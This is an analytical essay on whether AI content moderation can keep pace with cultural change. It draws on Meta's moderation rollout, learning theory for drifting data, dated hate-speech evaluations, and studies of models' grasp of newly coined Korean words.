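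*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's moderation systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. One employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help, above all in "a highly nuanced case".

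Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more actual violations. It added that users can appeal. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* shows that the company had already given the same figures in response to the earlier Financial Times report. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) noted that the figures come from internal tests without outside verification, and that the published accounts do not explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered.

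Even if the figures are correct, the employees could be right too, because an average does not separate new cases from familiar ones. Suppose a test contains 99,000 familiar posts and 1,000 new ones, with these invented results:

| | Mistakes on familiar posts | Mistakes on new posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 9,900 | 200 | 10,100 |
| Software | 8,487 | 300 | 8,787 |

The software makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall but 50 per cent more on the new posts. It could get every new post wrong and still show the same overall improvement if it made 7,787 mistakes on the familiar ones. The opposite is equally possible, and the software may be better at both kinds of post.

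Reducing errors on familiar posts is still worthwhile. Meta estimated that about one in ten of its removals in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake, and most of the people affected presumably had ordinary posts. The employees' evidence is also limited, because a few anonymous statements cannot establish an error rate.

Independent evidence on appeals is thin but worrying. Infobae reported that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, logged 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The counts include only incidents the group documented, and they are not proof that AI caused each removal or that each removal was wrong. Across all the platforms it tracks, users reported appealing in 296 cases. Only 98 of those had a documented response, and it is unclear whether a person wrote it. In June, the Oversight Board recommended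 more effective appeals, with human review of difficult cases.

In October the Board also began research on how companies should use language models for moderation, which it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Its co-chairs had asked Meta to publish results for different cultures and conflict zones, which might help test part of the employees' complaint about missed nuance. To find out whether the software handles new cases as well as people do, Meta would also have to count mistakes separately for posts that use recent slang or fall under a recently changed rule.

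## Whether data collection can keep pace with change

A ruling by a policy team can become training data as soon as moderators label posts according to it. How much this helps depends on how fast the labels arrive compared with how fast the right answers change. Alkhatib and Bernstein argued that culture always shifts, but they did not estimate how fast it shifts or how fast data can be collected. Computer scientists have studied this problem mathematically since at least 1991 and have a fairly precise answer for slow, steady change.

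### Too few examples or too old

Suppose a platform retrains its classifier on the r most recent labelled posts. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the resulting error into two parts: statistical error, because a small sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and drift error, because a large sample reaches back to a time when the posts or the standards were different.

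The statistical error is of order √(ν/r), where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that remove every post with a toxicity score above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can keep or remove any single post, but they cannot remove a post and keep another with a higher score. For a formula that adds up weighted features, ν is one more than the number of features.

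The drift error is at most of order rΔ. Δ is the drift rate, the most that the error rate of any available rule can change from one example to the next. If every change goes in the same direction, an example from r steps ago can be out of date by as much as rΔ. Together,

error ≲ √(ν/r) + rΔ.

This is the error beyond what the best available rule would make on today's posts, so it excludes unavoidable mistakes, such as those caused by disagreement among moderators.

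### The best window

A larger r reduces the statistical part and increases the drift part. Ignoring constants, the sum is close to its minimum when the two are equal:

√(ν/r) = rΔ

r³ = ν/Δ²

r = (ν/Δ²)^(1/3)

With this value of r, each part equals (νΔ)^(1/3).

Suppose ν is 10 and Δ is one in a million. On a platform that labels 1,000 posts a day, a rule's error rate can then change by up to 0.1 percentage points a day.

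| Recent examples used | Statistical part | Drift part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 21,500 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 500,000 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.504 |

The best window is about 21,500 examples, or three weeks of labels, which makes each part of the error about 0.02. (The exact minimum is at about 13,600 examples, but the sum there is only slightly lower, at 0.041.) Even if the platform had kept five years of labels, about 1.8 million, it would still do best under this formula to train on only the last three weeks.

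Faster collection helps. If the platform labels 10,000 posts a day and the culture still changes at the same daily rate, Δ falls to one in ten million. The best window then grows to 100,000 examples but covers only the last ten days instead of about 21, and each part of the error falls to 0.01.

This is still a modest gain for ten times the work, because the error falls only with the cube root of the collection rate. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels a day, and quartering it takes 64 times as many. If a label costs 50 cents, the daily cost rises from $500 to $4,000 and then to $32,000.

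The stock of data is everything the platform holds, and the flow is the rate at which new examples arrive. Without drift, statistical error approaches zero as the stock grows, but with steady drift of this kind, the flow sets a minimum error that a larger stock cannot lower. This supports Alkhatib and Bernstein's view that more data will not eliminate errors caused by cultural change, and also their opponents' view that more data can make such errors rarer, as long as the data are new.

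### How researchers arrived at the bound

Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, studied how much the correct rule could change between examples while a learner kept its error below ε. The distribution of inputs stayed fixed. For some simple classes of rules, they proved that no algorithm could tolerate change greater than a constant times ε²/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. They also found a general algorithm that came within a logarithmic factor of this limit but was too slow to be practical. A faster one tolerated change of order ε³/(d ln(1/ε)).

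According to Mazzetto and Upfal, Peter Bartlett introduced the now common assumption that drift per step has a fixed limit in 1992. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) used his models to study a harder problem in which the inputs and the right labels can change and no available rule has to be perfect. Barve and Long proved that a learner can stay within ε of the best rule only if the drift per example is at most of order ε³/d, and that a slightly lower rate is enough. Mazzetto and Upfal credit *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1998) with an algorithm whose error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), which matches the limit.

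Barve and Long also considered the case where the inputs change but the rule stays fixed and the labels contain no mistakes. A learner can then tolerate drift of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers above would give an error of about 0.003 instead of 0.02. This suggests that it is easier to keep up with a new slur under an unchanged ban than with a changed standard. But the result assumes that one of the available rules is exactly right, which is doubtful for hate speech.

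These earlier methods required the drift rate in advance, which a platform normally doesn't have. Mazzetto and Upfal removed this requirement. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example and keeps doubling it. At each step it compares the most recent r examples with the most recent 2r and stops when the difference is too large to be due to chance.

To compare the two halves, the algorithm reverses the labels of the newer half and looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all 2r examples. If the right answers have not changed, any rule that fits the older half fails on the reversed half, so no rule does much better than 50 per cent. If they have changed, some rule can do better, and its margin over 50 per cent indicates the size of the change. The chosen window is as good, up to a constant factor, as one chosen with full knowledge of the drift. However,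 the method still requires collecting fresh labels.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound describes the worst case. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that for any algorithm there is some pattern of change that causes an error of this order with a probability of at least one in eight. The proof does not show that real language changes this way.

Some change goes back and forth. In one example, the right labels for two small groups of cases keep flipping, so the labels change by Δ at every step but past labels never differ from the present ones by more than about Δ. A long archive then works well, and with enough data the error approaches the order of one in a million instead of 0.02. The same might be true of posts about a football club that are hostile on match days and friendly otherwise, so last season's posts could be as useful as last week's.

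Engineers can also learn to predict some kinds of change. If the share of posts using "gammon" as an insult rises by one percentage point a month, they can project the trend forward instead of averaging over past months. Mazzetto and Upfal cite Freund and Mansour (1997) on rapid change in a constant direction, which allows a better algorithm. Projection helps little with a new slur, because there is no earlier trend to extend.

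The formula is also uninformative for very flexible models. If ν is a million and Δ is still one in a million, the error limit is 1, which no classifier can exceed anyway. Large neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests. A model that already handles ordinary language well may need only a small adjustment, so its error could be much lower than the limit.

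*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) examines a related problem that is closer to the case of new words. The task is to estimate how often each item occurs while items appear and disappear, as products do in an online shop. Earlier adaptive methods needed a fixed list of items, but Mazzetto's does not. Its error limit includes the combined frequency of all items too rare to be expected even once in the window.

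A short data collection window can miss rare cases altogether. A word that appears in one post in 50,000 has about a 65 per cent chance of being absent from 21,500 posts. A team needs a long archive to capture rare combinations, but a short one to keep up with changes in meanings and standards. It can reasonably keep examples of rare cases for longer than the rest, if someone checks that their labels are still right.

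### Sudden breaks

When Facebook allowed breastfeeding photographs, the right label for a whole class of pictures changed at once rather than drifting gradually. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) studied sellers who set prices while demand changes, and found that the best achievable revenue and the best strategy differed sharply depending on whether demand changed smoothly or in bursts.

After a sudden change, the number of errors depends largely on how long it takes to collect enough new labels. Suppose a new standard affects 2,000 posts a day and the old classifier gets 90 per cent of them wrong. Moderators label 250 affected posts a day, and engineers need 5,000 labels and then five days to retrain and test the model. The classifier misjudges 1,800 posts a day for 25 days, or 45,000 in total. Doubling the labelling rate reduces this to 27,000. Even if all the labels arrived immediately, the classifier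 would make 9,000 errors during retraining and testing. A larger archive from before the change would not reduce these totals.

A small change in the standard can cause errors for longer than a large one. Suppose the new standard changes the right label for only 1 per cent of posts. A classifier trained on a very large old archive then has an additional error of about 0.01. A classifier trained only on the r posts since the change has an error of order √(10/r), which does not fall to 0.01 until r reaches 100,000.

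A team that collects 1,000 labels a day and chooses between these two classifiers by overall error would therefore keep the old one for 100 days. During that time, the old classifier would continue to misjudge the affected posts. The team can avoid this by relabelling the affected examples in the archive, if it can find them.

### What old data are worth

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) proved in *Time and the Value of Data* that an unlimited amount of old data can be worth less than a limited recent set. For example, suppose 10 per cent of posts containing "gammon" once used it as an insult, and 12 per cent do now. An infinite archive of old posts would give a figure of exactly 10 per cent, which is now two percentage points too low. A random sample of 264 current posts has a typical error of the same size, so a larger current sample will usually be more accurate than the archive.

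The general proof concerns models that estimate how likely each possible text is. With unlimited data from an earlier time t, the average penalty on today's text is

H(P₀) + KL(P₀‖Pₜ).

P₀ and Pₜ are the probabilities of different texts today and at an earlier time t. H(P₀) is the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model of today's text. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for using the old probabilities, and it is above zero whenever the two sets of probabilities differ. More old data can't remove this penalty because they bring the model closer to Pₜ, but enough current data can make it as small as desired.

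The theorem applies to any difference, but a small one may hardly matter in practice. If the share of insults had risen only from 10 to 10.1 per cent, it would take about 91,000 current posts to match the infinite archive. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how quickly real data lose value.

Valavi and colleagues measured how quickly training text becomes less useful, with posts and comments written on the discussion site Reddit between 2006 and 2018. They divided the text by date and trained separate models to predict the next word, using between 1.25 million and 40 million words from each period. Then they tested each model on text from the other periods and calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100MB of text was only as useful for training as 50MB of current text.

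The model was a small variant of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 44.9 million adjustable weights. The seven-year figure may be too high or too low for today's much larger models. According to another theorem in the paper, old data lose a larger share of their value as the dataset grows, which would make the decline faster. But a large model with broad training may need only a few examples to pick up a new usage. The site also attracted more users and topics over these years, so some of the decline probably reflects changes in who was writing and what they wrote about.

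In a companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) compared individual Reddit forums. They fitted a curve in which data lose a constant share of their value each year, and calculated how long the data took to lose half their value.

| Forum | Time to lose half the value |
|---|---|
| History | over 100 years |
| Relationships | 67 years |
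| Technology | 12.8 years |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 years |
| Politics | 4.6 years |
| World news | 3.0 years |
| Hockey | 2.8 years |

The longest times are extrapolations far beyond the years the data cover. Still, the times differ so much that a single answer about the pace of cultural change seems unhelpful. A platform might keep old posts about relationships for decades but replace its posts about politics every few years.

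The smooth curve can also hide a sudden drop. Most of the decline in the value of political posts from 2012 came in 2015, as the American presidential campaign began, and their value was lowest in February 2016. A team that relied on the average of 4.6 years would have been badly prepared for that drop.

These figures measure how well old text predicts new words, not how well old labels predict new labels. When a hockey team signs a player, old posts become less useful for predicting the next name in a sentence, but the signing doesn't change which posts are abusive. A new standard for abuse does change which posts are abusive, without making old posts less useful for predicting words.

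Valavi and colleagues (2022) also worked out when a company should discard old data. Deleting half of a dataset helps only if the remaining half is more than twice as valuable per example as the whole was. They acknowledged that giving old examples less weight is better in principle than deleting them, but the right weights depend on the size of the dataset, so a growing company would have to keep recalculating them. They concluded that as a company grows, it should rely less on stored data and more on new data, and retrain its models more often.

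### Newer measurements

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) repeated this kind of test with larger models and text from the wider web. They used three collections that began in 2013 and ended between 2022 and 2025. For each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year's text and tested it on every other year's. They then compared its error with that of the model trained on the test year. The extra error was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap.

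The error also grew faster when a model predicted text written after its training data than text written before it. Platforms always face the harder case, because their models learn from past posts and judge future ones.

This is good evidence that the decline is not limited to Reddit or to one tiny model, although a model with 411 million weights is still small by current standards. But some of the change came from how the data were collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, greatly expanded the range of sites it covered, and the mix of websites changed most that year. Text that seems to be AI-written also became more common after 2022.

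Old models can remain useful for some tasks. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) compared models with different training cutoffs on financial news. The model with the latest cutoff did better than the older ones did on average, but even the earliest models performed strongly. The advantage of a later cutoff was smaller than in an earlier study, possibly because all the models had received further training on text from before 1999. This fits the point that a cultural shift causes errors only when it affects the decision.

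### Retraining and its costs

Frequent retraining is the obvious reply to the claim that data always come too late. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) distinguishes three ways to do it. Conventional updating happens occasionally, in response to problems that users or auditors notice. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, but engineers still collect new data only when they need them. Continuous updating makes data collection part of everyday work and regularly feeds the new data back into the model.

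Even continuous updating cannot remove the delay before the right label is known. If a platform gets its labels from appeals that take 14 days, a drift rate of 0.001 a day can add 0.014 to the error. Collecting ten times as many labels does not reduce that amount, because the culture still changes during the 14 days. Monthly retraining leaves the model another 15 days out of date on average, which can add 0.015. Weekly retraining would reduce this to about 0.0035. Once a platform is collecting many labels, it may gain more from faster appeals and shorter testing than from more labels.

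Hatherley points out that newer models are not always better. Additional training data can lower overall accuracy or make a model worse for the group it already served worst. Changing only the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model. Engineers therefore need to test each update, which takes time the platform is trying to save.

An update can also change decisions in ways that users don't expect. In one of Hatherley's examples, a doctor enters the same information for two patients with the same symptoms, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't tell whether the software got better or worse. A video creator would be in a similar position if an unannounced update removed advertising from a video much like one that had earned money the day before.

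Reviewers who work with the software have to adjust as well. Over time they learn when to trust its decisions, but an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which the combined accuracy of people and software fell sharply after an update and recovered as the users adapted. If a platform retrained its model every week, reviewers might not have time to adapt before the next change. Clear notices of changes could help, but engineers often don't know how an update has changed a large model's behaviour.

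Retraining may also fail to restore all of the performance that a model loses as its data becomes outdated. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents language models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, cites a study of eight tasks by Luu and colleagues (2022), in which further training on newer text recovered only part of the loss.

*TARDIS* (2025) offers a method that takes fewer resources and does not retrain the model. Engineers average the lists of numbers that the model computes for texts from the training period and for texts from the new period, then add the difference between the two averages whenever the model processes a new text. This improved accuracy by up to 19.2 per cent. The method could help when the language has changed, but not when people write the same posts as before and judge them differently, because the two averages are then the same and the correction is zero.

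Better monitoring can at least show a team when retraining is worthwhile. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 models on 12 datasets with dated examples and predicted each model's score in the following year. Using only the latest year's score instead of the average of all past scores reduced the prediction error by about a third. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth. A platform that judges its classifier by an average over several years may therefore notice a decline too late.

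### What would settle the question

A platform could answer much of this question from its own records. For each past week, engineers would train the same model using only the labels that existed at that time. They would vary the length of the archive and the number of new labels per day, then test each version on the following week's posts. They would count errors separately for rare combinations, new forms, changed meanings and changed standards, and by the number of days since each case first appeared.

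If a greater flow of labels left first-day errors unchanged but made them disappear sooner, collection would only be reducing how long errors last. More data would be preventing some errors if a longer or broader archive reduced the number on the first day. Valavi and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues have shown how to run such comparisons with dated text, but next-word prediction cannot show whether a post should stay up. To test that, people would have to relabel a sample of the old posts, applying the standards of the time but using later knowledge of what the words meant, because the original moderators may also have missed new slurs.

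## How models perform as language changes

Di Bonaventura and colleagues had 20 language models classify 3,000 English Reddit posts as "respectful" or "toxic". The posts were written between 2017 and 2022, and annotators had labelled them as hateful or not.

### A decline that comes mostly from the sample

GPT-4o had the best overall score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Its F1 on harmless posts stayed at about 0.75. Most of the other models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect the cause is outdated associations, such as "gammon" with ham.

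A lack of later language in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, after the last post, and all the models with known training cutoffs had cutoffs in 2021 or later.

Most of GPT-4o's decline probably comes from a change in the sample. F1 depends on how common hateful posts are as well as on how well a model judges them. The smallest FLAN-T5 model scored zero on hateful posts in every year, presumably because it labelled every post harmless. Its F1 on harmless posts still rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which would mean that hateful posts fell from about 50 per cent of the sample in 2017 to about 30 per cent in 2022.

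The same method gives GPT-4o's approximate errors per 1,000 posts. The last row keeps the 2017 error rates and changes only the share of hateful posts.

| | Hateful posts | Caught | Missed | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 150 | 0.76 |
| 2022 | 300 | 238 | 62 | 251 | 0.60 |
| 2017 error rates, 2022 mix | 300 | 240 | 60 | 210 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o caught about 80 per cent of the hateful posts in both years. The change in the mix of hateful and harmless posts accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in F1. The rest comes from an increase in false alarms, from 30 to 36 per cent of harmless posts. That increase may be due to chance, because the 2017 sample contained only about 120 posts. A rate of 30 per cent measured on 60 harmless posts has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

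GPT-3.5-turbo is a better test of unfamiliar language because its training data ended in September 2021, before anyone wrote the 2022 posts. It moderated poorly in both years but did no worse in 2022. By the same calculation, it caught 86 per cent of hateful posts in 2017 and 91 per cent in 2022, and wrongly flagged two-thirds of harmless posts in both years, even though its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.68 to 0.53. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, caught about a third of the hateful posts in both years.

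These results are weak evidence on whether models decay or keep up, because few posts in any year depend on a new word. If 2 per cent of hateful posts did, a model could miss all of them and lose at most two percentage points of recall.

### More examples and higher benchmark scores

The same study includes a comparison of four versions of a RoBERTa classifier, each trained on more data than the last. Researchers had trained them on successive rounds of Dynabench, a project in which people write examples to fool a model and the researchers add those examples to its training data.

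On HateCheck, a fixed set of test sentences, the score rose from 0.62 for the first version to 0.95 for the fourth. On the dated Reddit posts, the average score was 0.60 for the first version and 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59 for the others. The extra training examples therefore improved only the HateCheck score. These examples were artificial, and additional ordinary posts might still have helped. But the results show that a better benchmark score may be a poor guide to performance on real posts from several years.

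A benchmark such as HateCheck stays the same after publication, even as the language it is meant to represent changes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four fixed benchmarks and compared each ranking with the models' ranking on the Reddit posts. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Rankings from the fixed benchmarks were somewhat more similar to each other, with an average correlation of 0.36.

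With only 20 models, the estimates are imprecise. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the comparison with the Reddit posts all include zero, so the negative figures are not enough to show that a good benchmark score predicts a bad result over time. But none of the intervals extends above 0.24, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. A platform that chose its model by benchmark score alone would have had little reason to expect it to also do best on its users' posts.

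### Replacing one word

The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one contained a word or phrase that had emerged between 2020 and 2023. A model that interprets the new term correctly should give both sentences the same label. GPT-4o gave them different labels in 9.4 per cent of pairs and Perspective API in 2.9 per cent. Six of the 20 models did so in more than 10 per cent.

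Larger models generally scored better on the dated Reddit posts, but they did not reliably change their verdicts less often. The base version of FLAN-T5 changed its verdict in 11 per cent of pairs, the large version in 16 per cent and the extra-large version in 14 per cent. The smallest version gave every sentence the same label, so its verdict never changed.

There was no comparison with sentences in which an ordinary synonym replaced the original word, so the changes in the models' answers can't be attributed to the novelty of the new words alone. When a model rates two answers almost equally, any small edit may change which one it gives. GPT-4o ran at its default settings, so it might also have given different answers to the same sentence on two occasions. Only the changes beyond these two effects would be due to the novelty of the word.

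The dates of the words also make unfamiliarity a doubtful explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its verdict in 12 per cent of pairs with words from 2020, 22 per cent with words from 2021 and 12 per cent with words from 2022. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the rate should have been highest for the 2022 words, which appeared after the model's cutoff.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how models handle new slurs. The scores of the models that called every sentence harmless imply that only about 6 per cent of the sentences were hateful, or roughly 20 pairs. Most changed verdicts therefore added or removed a false alarm on a harmless sentence. False alarms matter to someone whose post is removed for using "doomscrolling", but a classifier could pass this test and still miss every new slur.

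### The earlier dispute about decay

Well before these tests, researchers disagreed about how quickly models decay. Florio and colleagues (2020) tested hate speech classifiers on Italian tweets from outside their training period, and the classifiers' F1 scores dropped by more than 10 to 15 per cent, according to *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026). In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) found that language models were worse at predicting text from after their training period, and that making them larger did not solve the problem. Luu and colleagues (2022) found losses on practical tasks too, although their size varied greatly by task.

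*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2022) found that models mostly did not get worse on later text at tasks such as recognising names and classifying sentiment, and some improved. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) updated BERT, an early language model from Google, with recent social media comments. The update helped BERT predict missing words, but it did not improve the classification of comments any more than training on comments from the same site regardless of date. Training on recent labelled comments did improve classification.

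Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of task. New names, such as those of a hockey team's latest players, make words harder to predict but often leave the right label unchanged. A sentiment classifier from last year can correctly label "I love my new ___" as positive without knowing the name of the phone, because "love" has not changed its meaning. Hate speech detection probably falls between word prediction and sentiment classification, since many insults are old but some labels depend entirely on one new word.

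The studies also measured different things, including how much a classifier deteriorates over time and how much newer training data helps. Suppose a classifier trained on posts from 2015 scores 80 per cent on posts from both 2016 and 2020. It has not deteriorated, but if a classifier trained on posts from 2019 scores 84 per cent on the 2020 posts, the platform would still gain four percentage points by updating. Agarwal and Nenkova found little deterioration but a benefit from newer training data, so their results are compatible with the case for retraining.

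Models can also do worse on posts older than their training data. *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian posts from 2013 to 2022, includes a test of a model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023. That model did worse on the earlier years, while a model trained on posts from all the years gave steadier results. A platform that has to judge old posts as well as new ones therefore has a reason to keep a long archive. The test does not show that the archive would help with next year's posts, because the steadier model had training examples from the whole period.

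### New forms: words coined after the cutoff

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) directly tested newer models on unfamiliar words. It collected 4,271 Korean words and phrases, estimated when each first appeared, and compared those dates with the training cutoffs of 21 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 but not GPT-6 Astra. Another AI model judged whether the models' definitions were correct.

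The 13 commercial models correctly defined 35 per cent of the words that predated their cutoffs and 11 per cent of the later ones when they saw only the word. One example sentence containing the word raised these figures to 52 and 31 per cent. When the models had to choose the missing word in a sentence from four options, they chose correctly for 91 per cent of the older words and 83 per cent of the newer ones. Moderation may sometimes need only this kind of partial understanding, because a model can recognise that a word is hostile without being able to define it.

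Kim and colleagues also let three models search the web for words newer than their cutoffs.

| Model | Words tested | Word alone | With one sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

This is good evidence that a model can look up a word it never saw in training. A moderator would probably get worse results with a slur from a private group, because Kim and colleagues found many of the words through news articles and web searches. Even so, for nine of the 46 words that were new to all three models, no model gave a correct definition.

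A model may not know words coined shortly before its training cutoff. In an analysis of five models over time, each could define only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from its own cutoff year. A word coined a few months before the cutoff has had little time to spread, so the training data may contain only a few examples of it. In the corpus that Kim and colleagues used to estimate exposure, words up to a year old appeared in a median of six documents, while words at least five years old appeared in a median of 14.

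Among words of the same age, the models did better on those that appeared more often in the corpus. Age also made a difference among equally frequent words. The corpus is only a rough guide to what the companies used for training, but the pattern suggests that some failures on recent words come from too few examples, and a larger collection could provide more.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*KoNeoBench*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing nine models on 1,785 words that had appeared in Korean news since 2020. The models averaged about 30 to 50 points out of 100 on most tasks. Most of them came out after many of the words did, so Lee and colleagues argue that training cutoffs cannot fully explain the low scores and that the rarity of the words may also matter. Even training data recent enough to include these words may have contained too few examples of them.

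How a new word is formed also affects how well models can define it. Korean speakers often make a word by keeping one syllable from each word of a phrase, which leaves few clues to its meaning. Kim and colleagues found that these abbreviations, along with blends of two words, were the hardest to define. A sentence of context helped most with blends. Official terms were easier because many were strings of familiar nouns. Online insults are probably more like the abbreviations and blends, particularly when their authors want to hide the meaning.

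*KoAGE* tests definitions, and a model that can define a slur may still misjudge a post that contains it. The models it tested also ran at low reasoning settings or with reasoning turned off, so their best performance may be higher. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) ran a test closer to moderation, using GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 and 100 recent expressions from Generation Alpha, the children born since about 2010. They reported serious failures of understanding, including of expressions that masked harassment. Those models are now old. Children's slang may also be rare in public text, so these failures, too, could be due to scarcity as much as novelty.

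None of these tests combines the two designs, because the hate speech studies do not sort new slurs by each model's cutoff and *KoAGE* does not test whether models can judge if a post should be removed.

### Changed meanings

A familiar word with a new meaning is harder to test than a new word, because researchers have to date the meaning, not just the word. Kim and colleagues left such words out for this reason. About 47 of the sentence pairs from Di Bonaventura and colleagues use them, such as "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel. GPT-4o changed its verdict in four of these pairs, or 8.5 per cent. That is close to its overall rate, but the sample is too small to show whether new meanings are easier or harder for the model than new words.

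*HALTT* could provide better material. Franzese and colleagues narrowed 21,263 candidates from existing lists of abusive terms to 19 words with both an ordinary and a derogatory sense, including "snowflake", "swine" and "curry". They checked how people used the words in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024, but did not test any moderation model.

All 19 words kept their original meanings, so a fair test has to include both the original and the offensive senses. A classifier that removed every post containing "snowflake" would catch all the posts that use it as an insult, but it would also remove weather reports. Franzese and colleagues also had trouble using language models to find the words. The models tended to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive, and two runs of the same model shared only about 20 per cent of their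 selections on average. They therefore combined ten runs from each of two models, kept the words that both models had selected, and checked these by hand.

Models can have difficulty with a word's changed meaning long after it has become common, as with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang measured how well systems agreed with community annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Across 300 posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59 per cent of the posts used the slur in its reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only after they had received explicit definitions.

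One of the systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so the test was a somewhat unfair measure of its performance. People had been using these slurs in their reclaimed sense for many years before any of the systems existed, so more recent data would not necessarily help. The models would need examples that show the difference between reclaimed and harmful uses, which often depends on who is speaking.

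### Rare combinations and changed standards

Posts from different years are a poor test of how a model handles rare combinations, because the model may miss them equally often every year and show no decline. Researchers would have to identify the unusual posts and score them separately, which none of these studies does.

The studies also provide almost no evidence about how models perform when standards change. The labels for the Reddit posts come from a dataset published in 2023, so annotators presumably applied the same standard to posts from all six years. If people in 2017 would have accepted a joke that the annotators considered hateful, the dataset does not record this. The labels therefore cannot be used to test whether a model misses a change in standards, and the stable performance of GPT-3.5-turbo is reassuring only about changes in the language.

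### A test that varies only the amount of data

Comparisons between existing models cannot isolate the effect of more data. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined more new words than GPT-4o, but the two models differ in size, training methods and cutoff date as well as in the amount of training data. A proper experiment would train several versions of one model on different amounts of text, such as 10 billion words and a trillion, while keeping the number of weights, the text sources and the cutoff date the same. Each version would then learn the moderation task from the same labelled posts.

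The researchers would test the versions on posts that contain slurs coined after the cutoff, and on copies of those posts with an older slur for the same group. The older slur provides the comparison that the experiment with sentence pairs lacked. These invented results show how two different effects of more data would look:

| | Missed with the older slur | Missed with the new slur | Difference |
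|---|---|---|---|
| Less data | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| More data, better in general | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| More data, better prepared for new words | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

Both larger datasets would reduce mistakes, but only the last result would show that more data had prepared the model for words it had never seen. The researchers should report missed slurs and false alarms separately instead of relying on F1, which can change with the share of hateful posts even if the model stays the same. They should also test the model on posts with harmless new words, since a model that flagged every unfamiliar word would catch all the new slurs.

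The researchers would need roughly 300 independent posts for each version to distinguish reliably between miss rates of 20 and 30 per cent. Ten posts for each of 30 slurs would provide less information than 300 posts that each contain a different slur, because a model that misinterprets a slur will probably misclassify most of the posts that contain it. For comparison, *KoAGE* contains only 82 words of any kind that are newer than GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff.

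Invented words could make up for the shortage. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) describes a test of whether models could recognise from context that tweets containing made-up slang were about opioids. Such words cannot have appeared in the training data with that meaning, so uncertainty about when the data ended does not affect the test. But they are an imperfect substitute for real slurs, because a real slur's sound or parts often hint at its meaning, and a search may find other people using it.

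## Whether people change their behaviour in response

The slurs in that experiment stayed the same whatever the model did with them, but on a real platform, people whose posts are removed can choose other words. This problem is separate from how fast culture changes. Mathematical models of drift assume that the rate of change doesn't depend on the classifier, so a platform that collects labels faster has more current data. But if people change what they write because of the classifier, each improvement to it helps produce new cases that it wasn't trained on.

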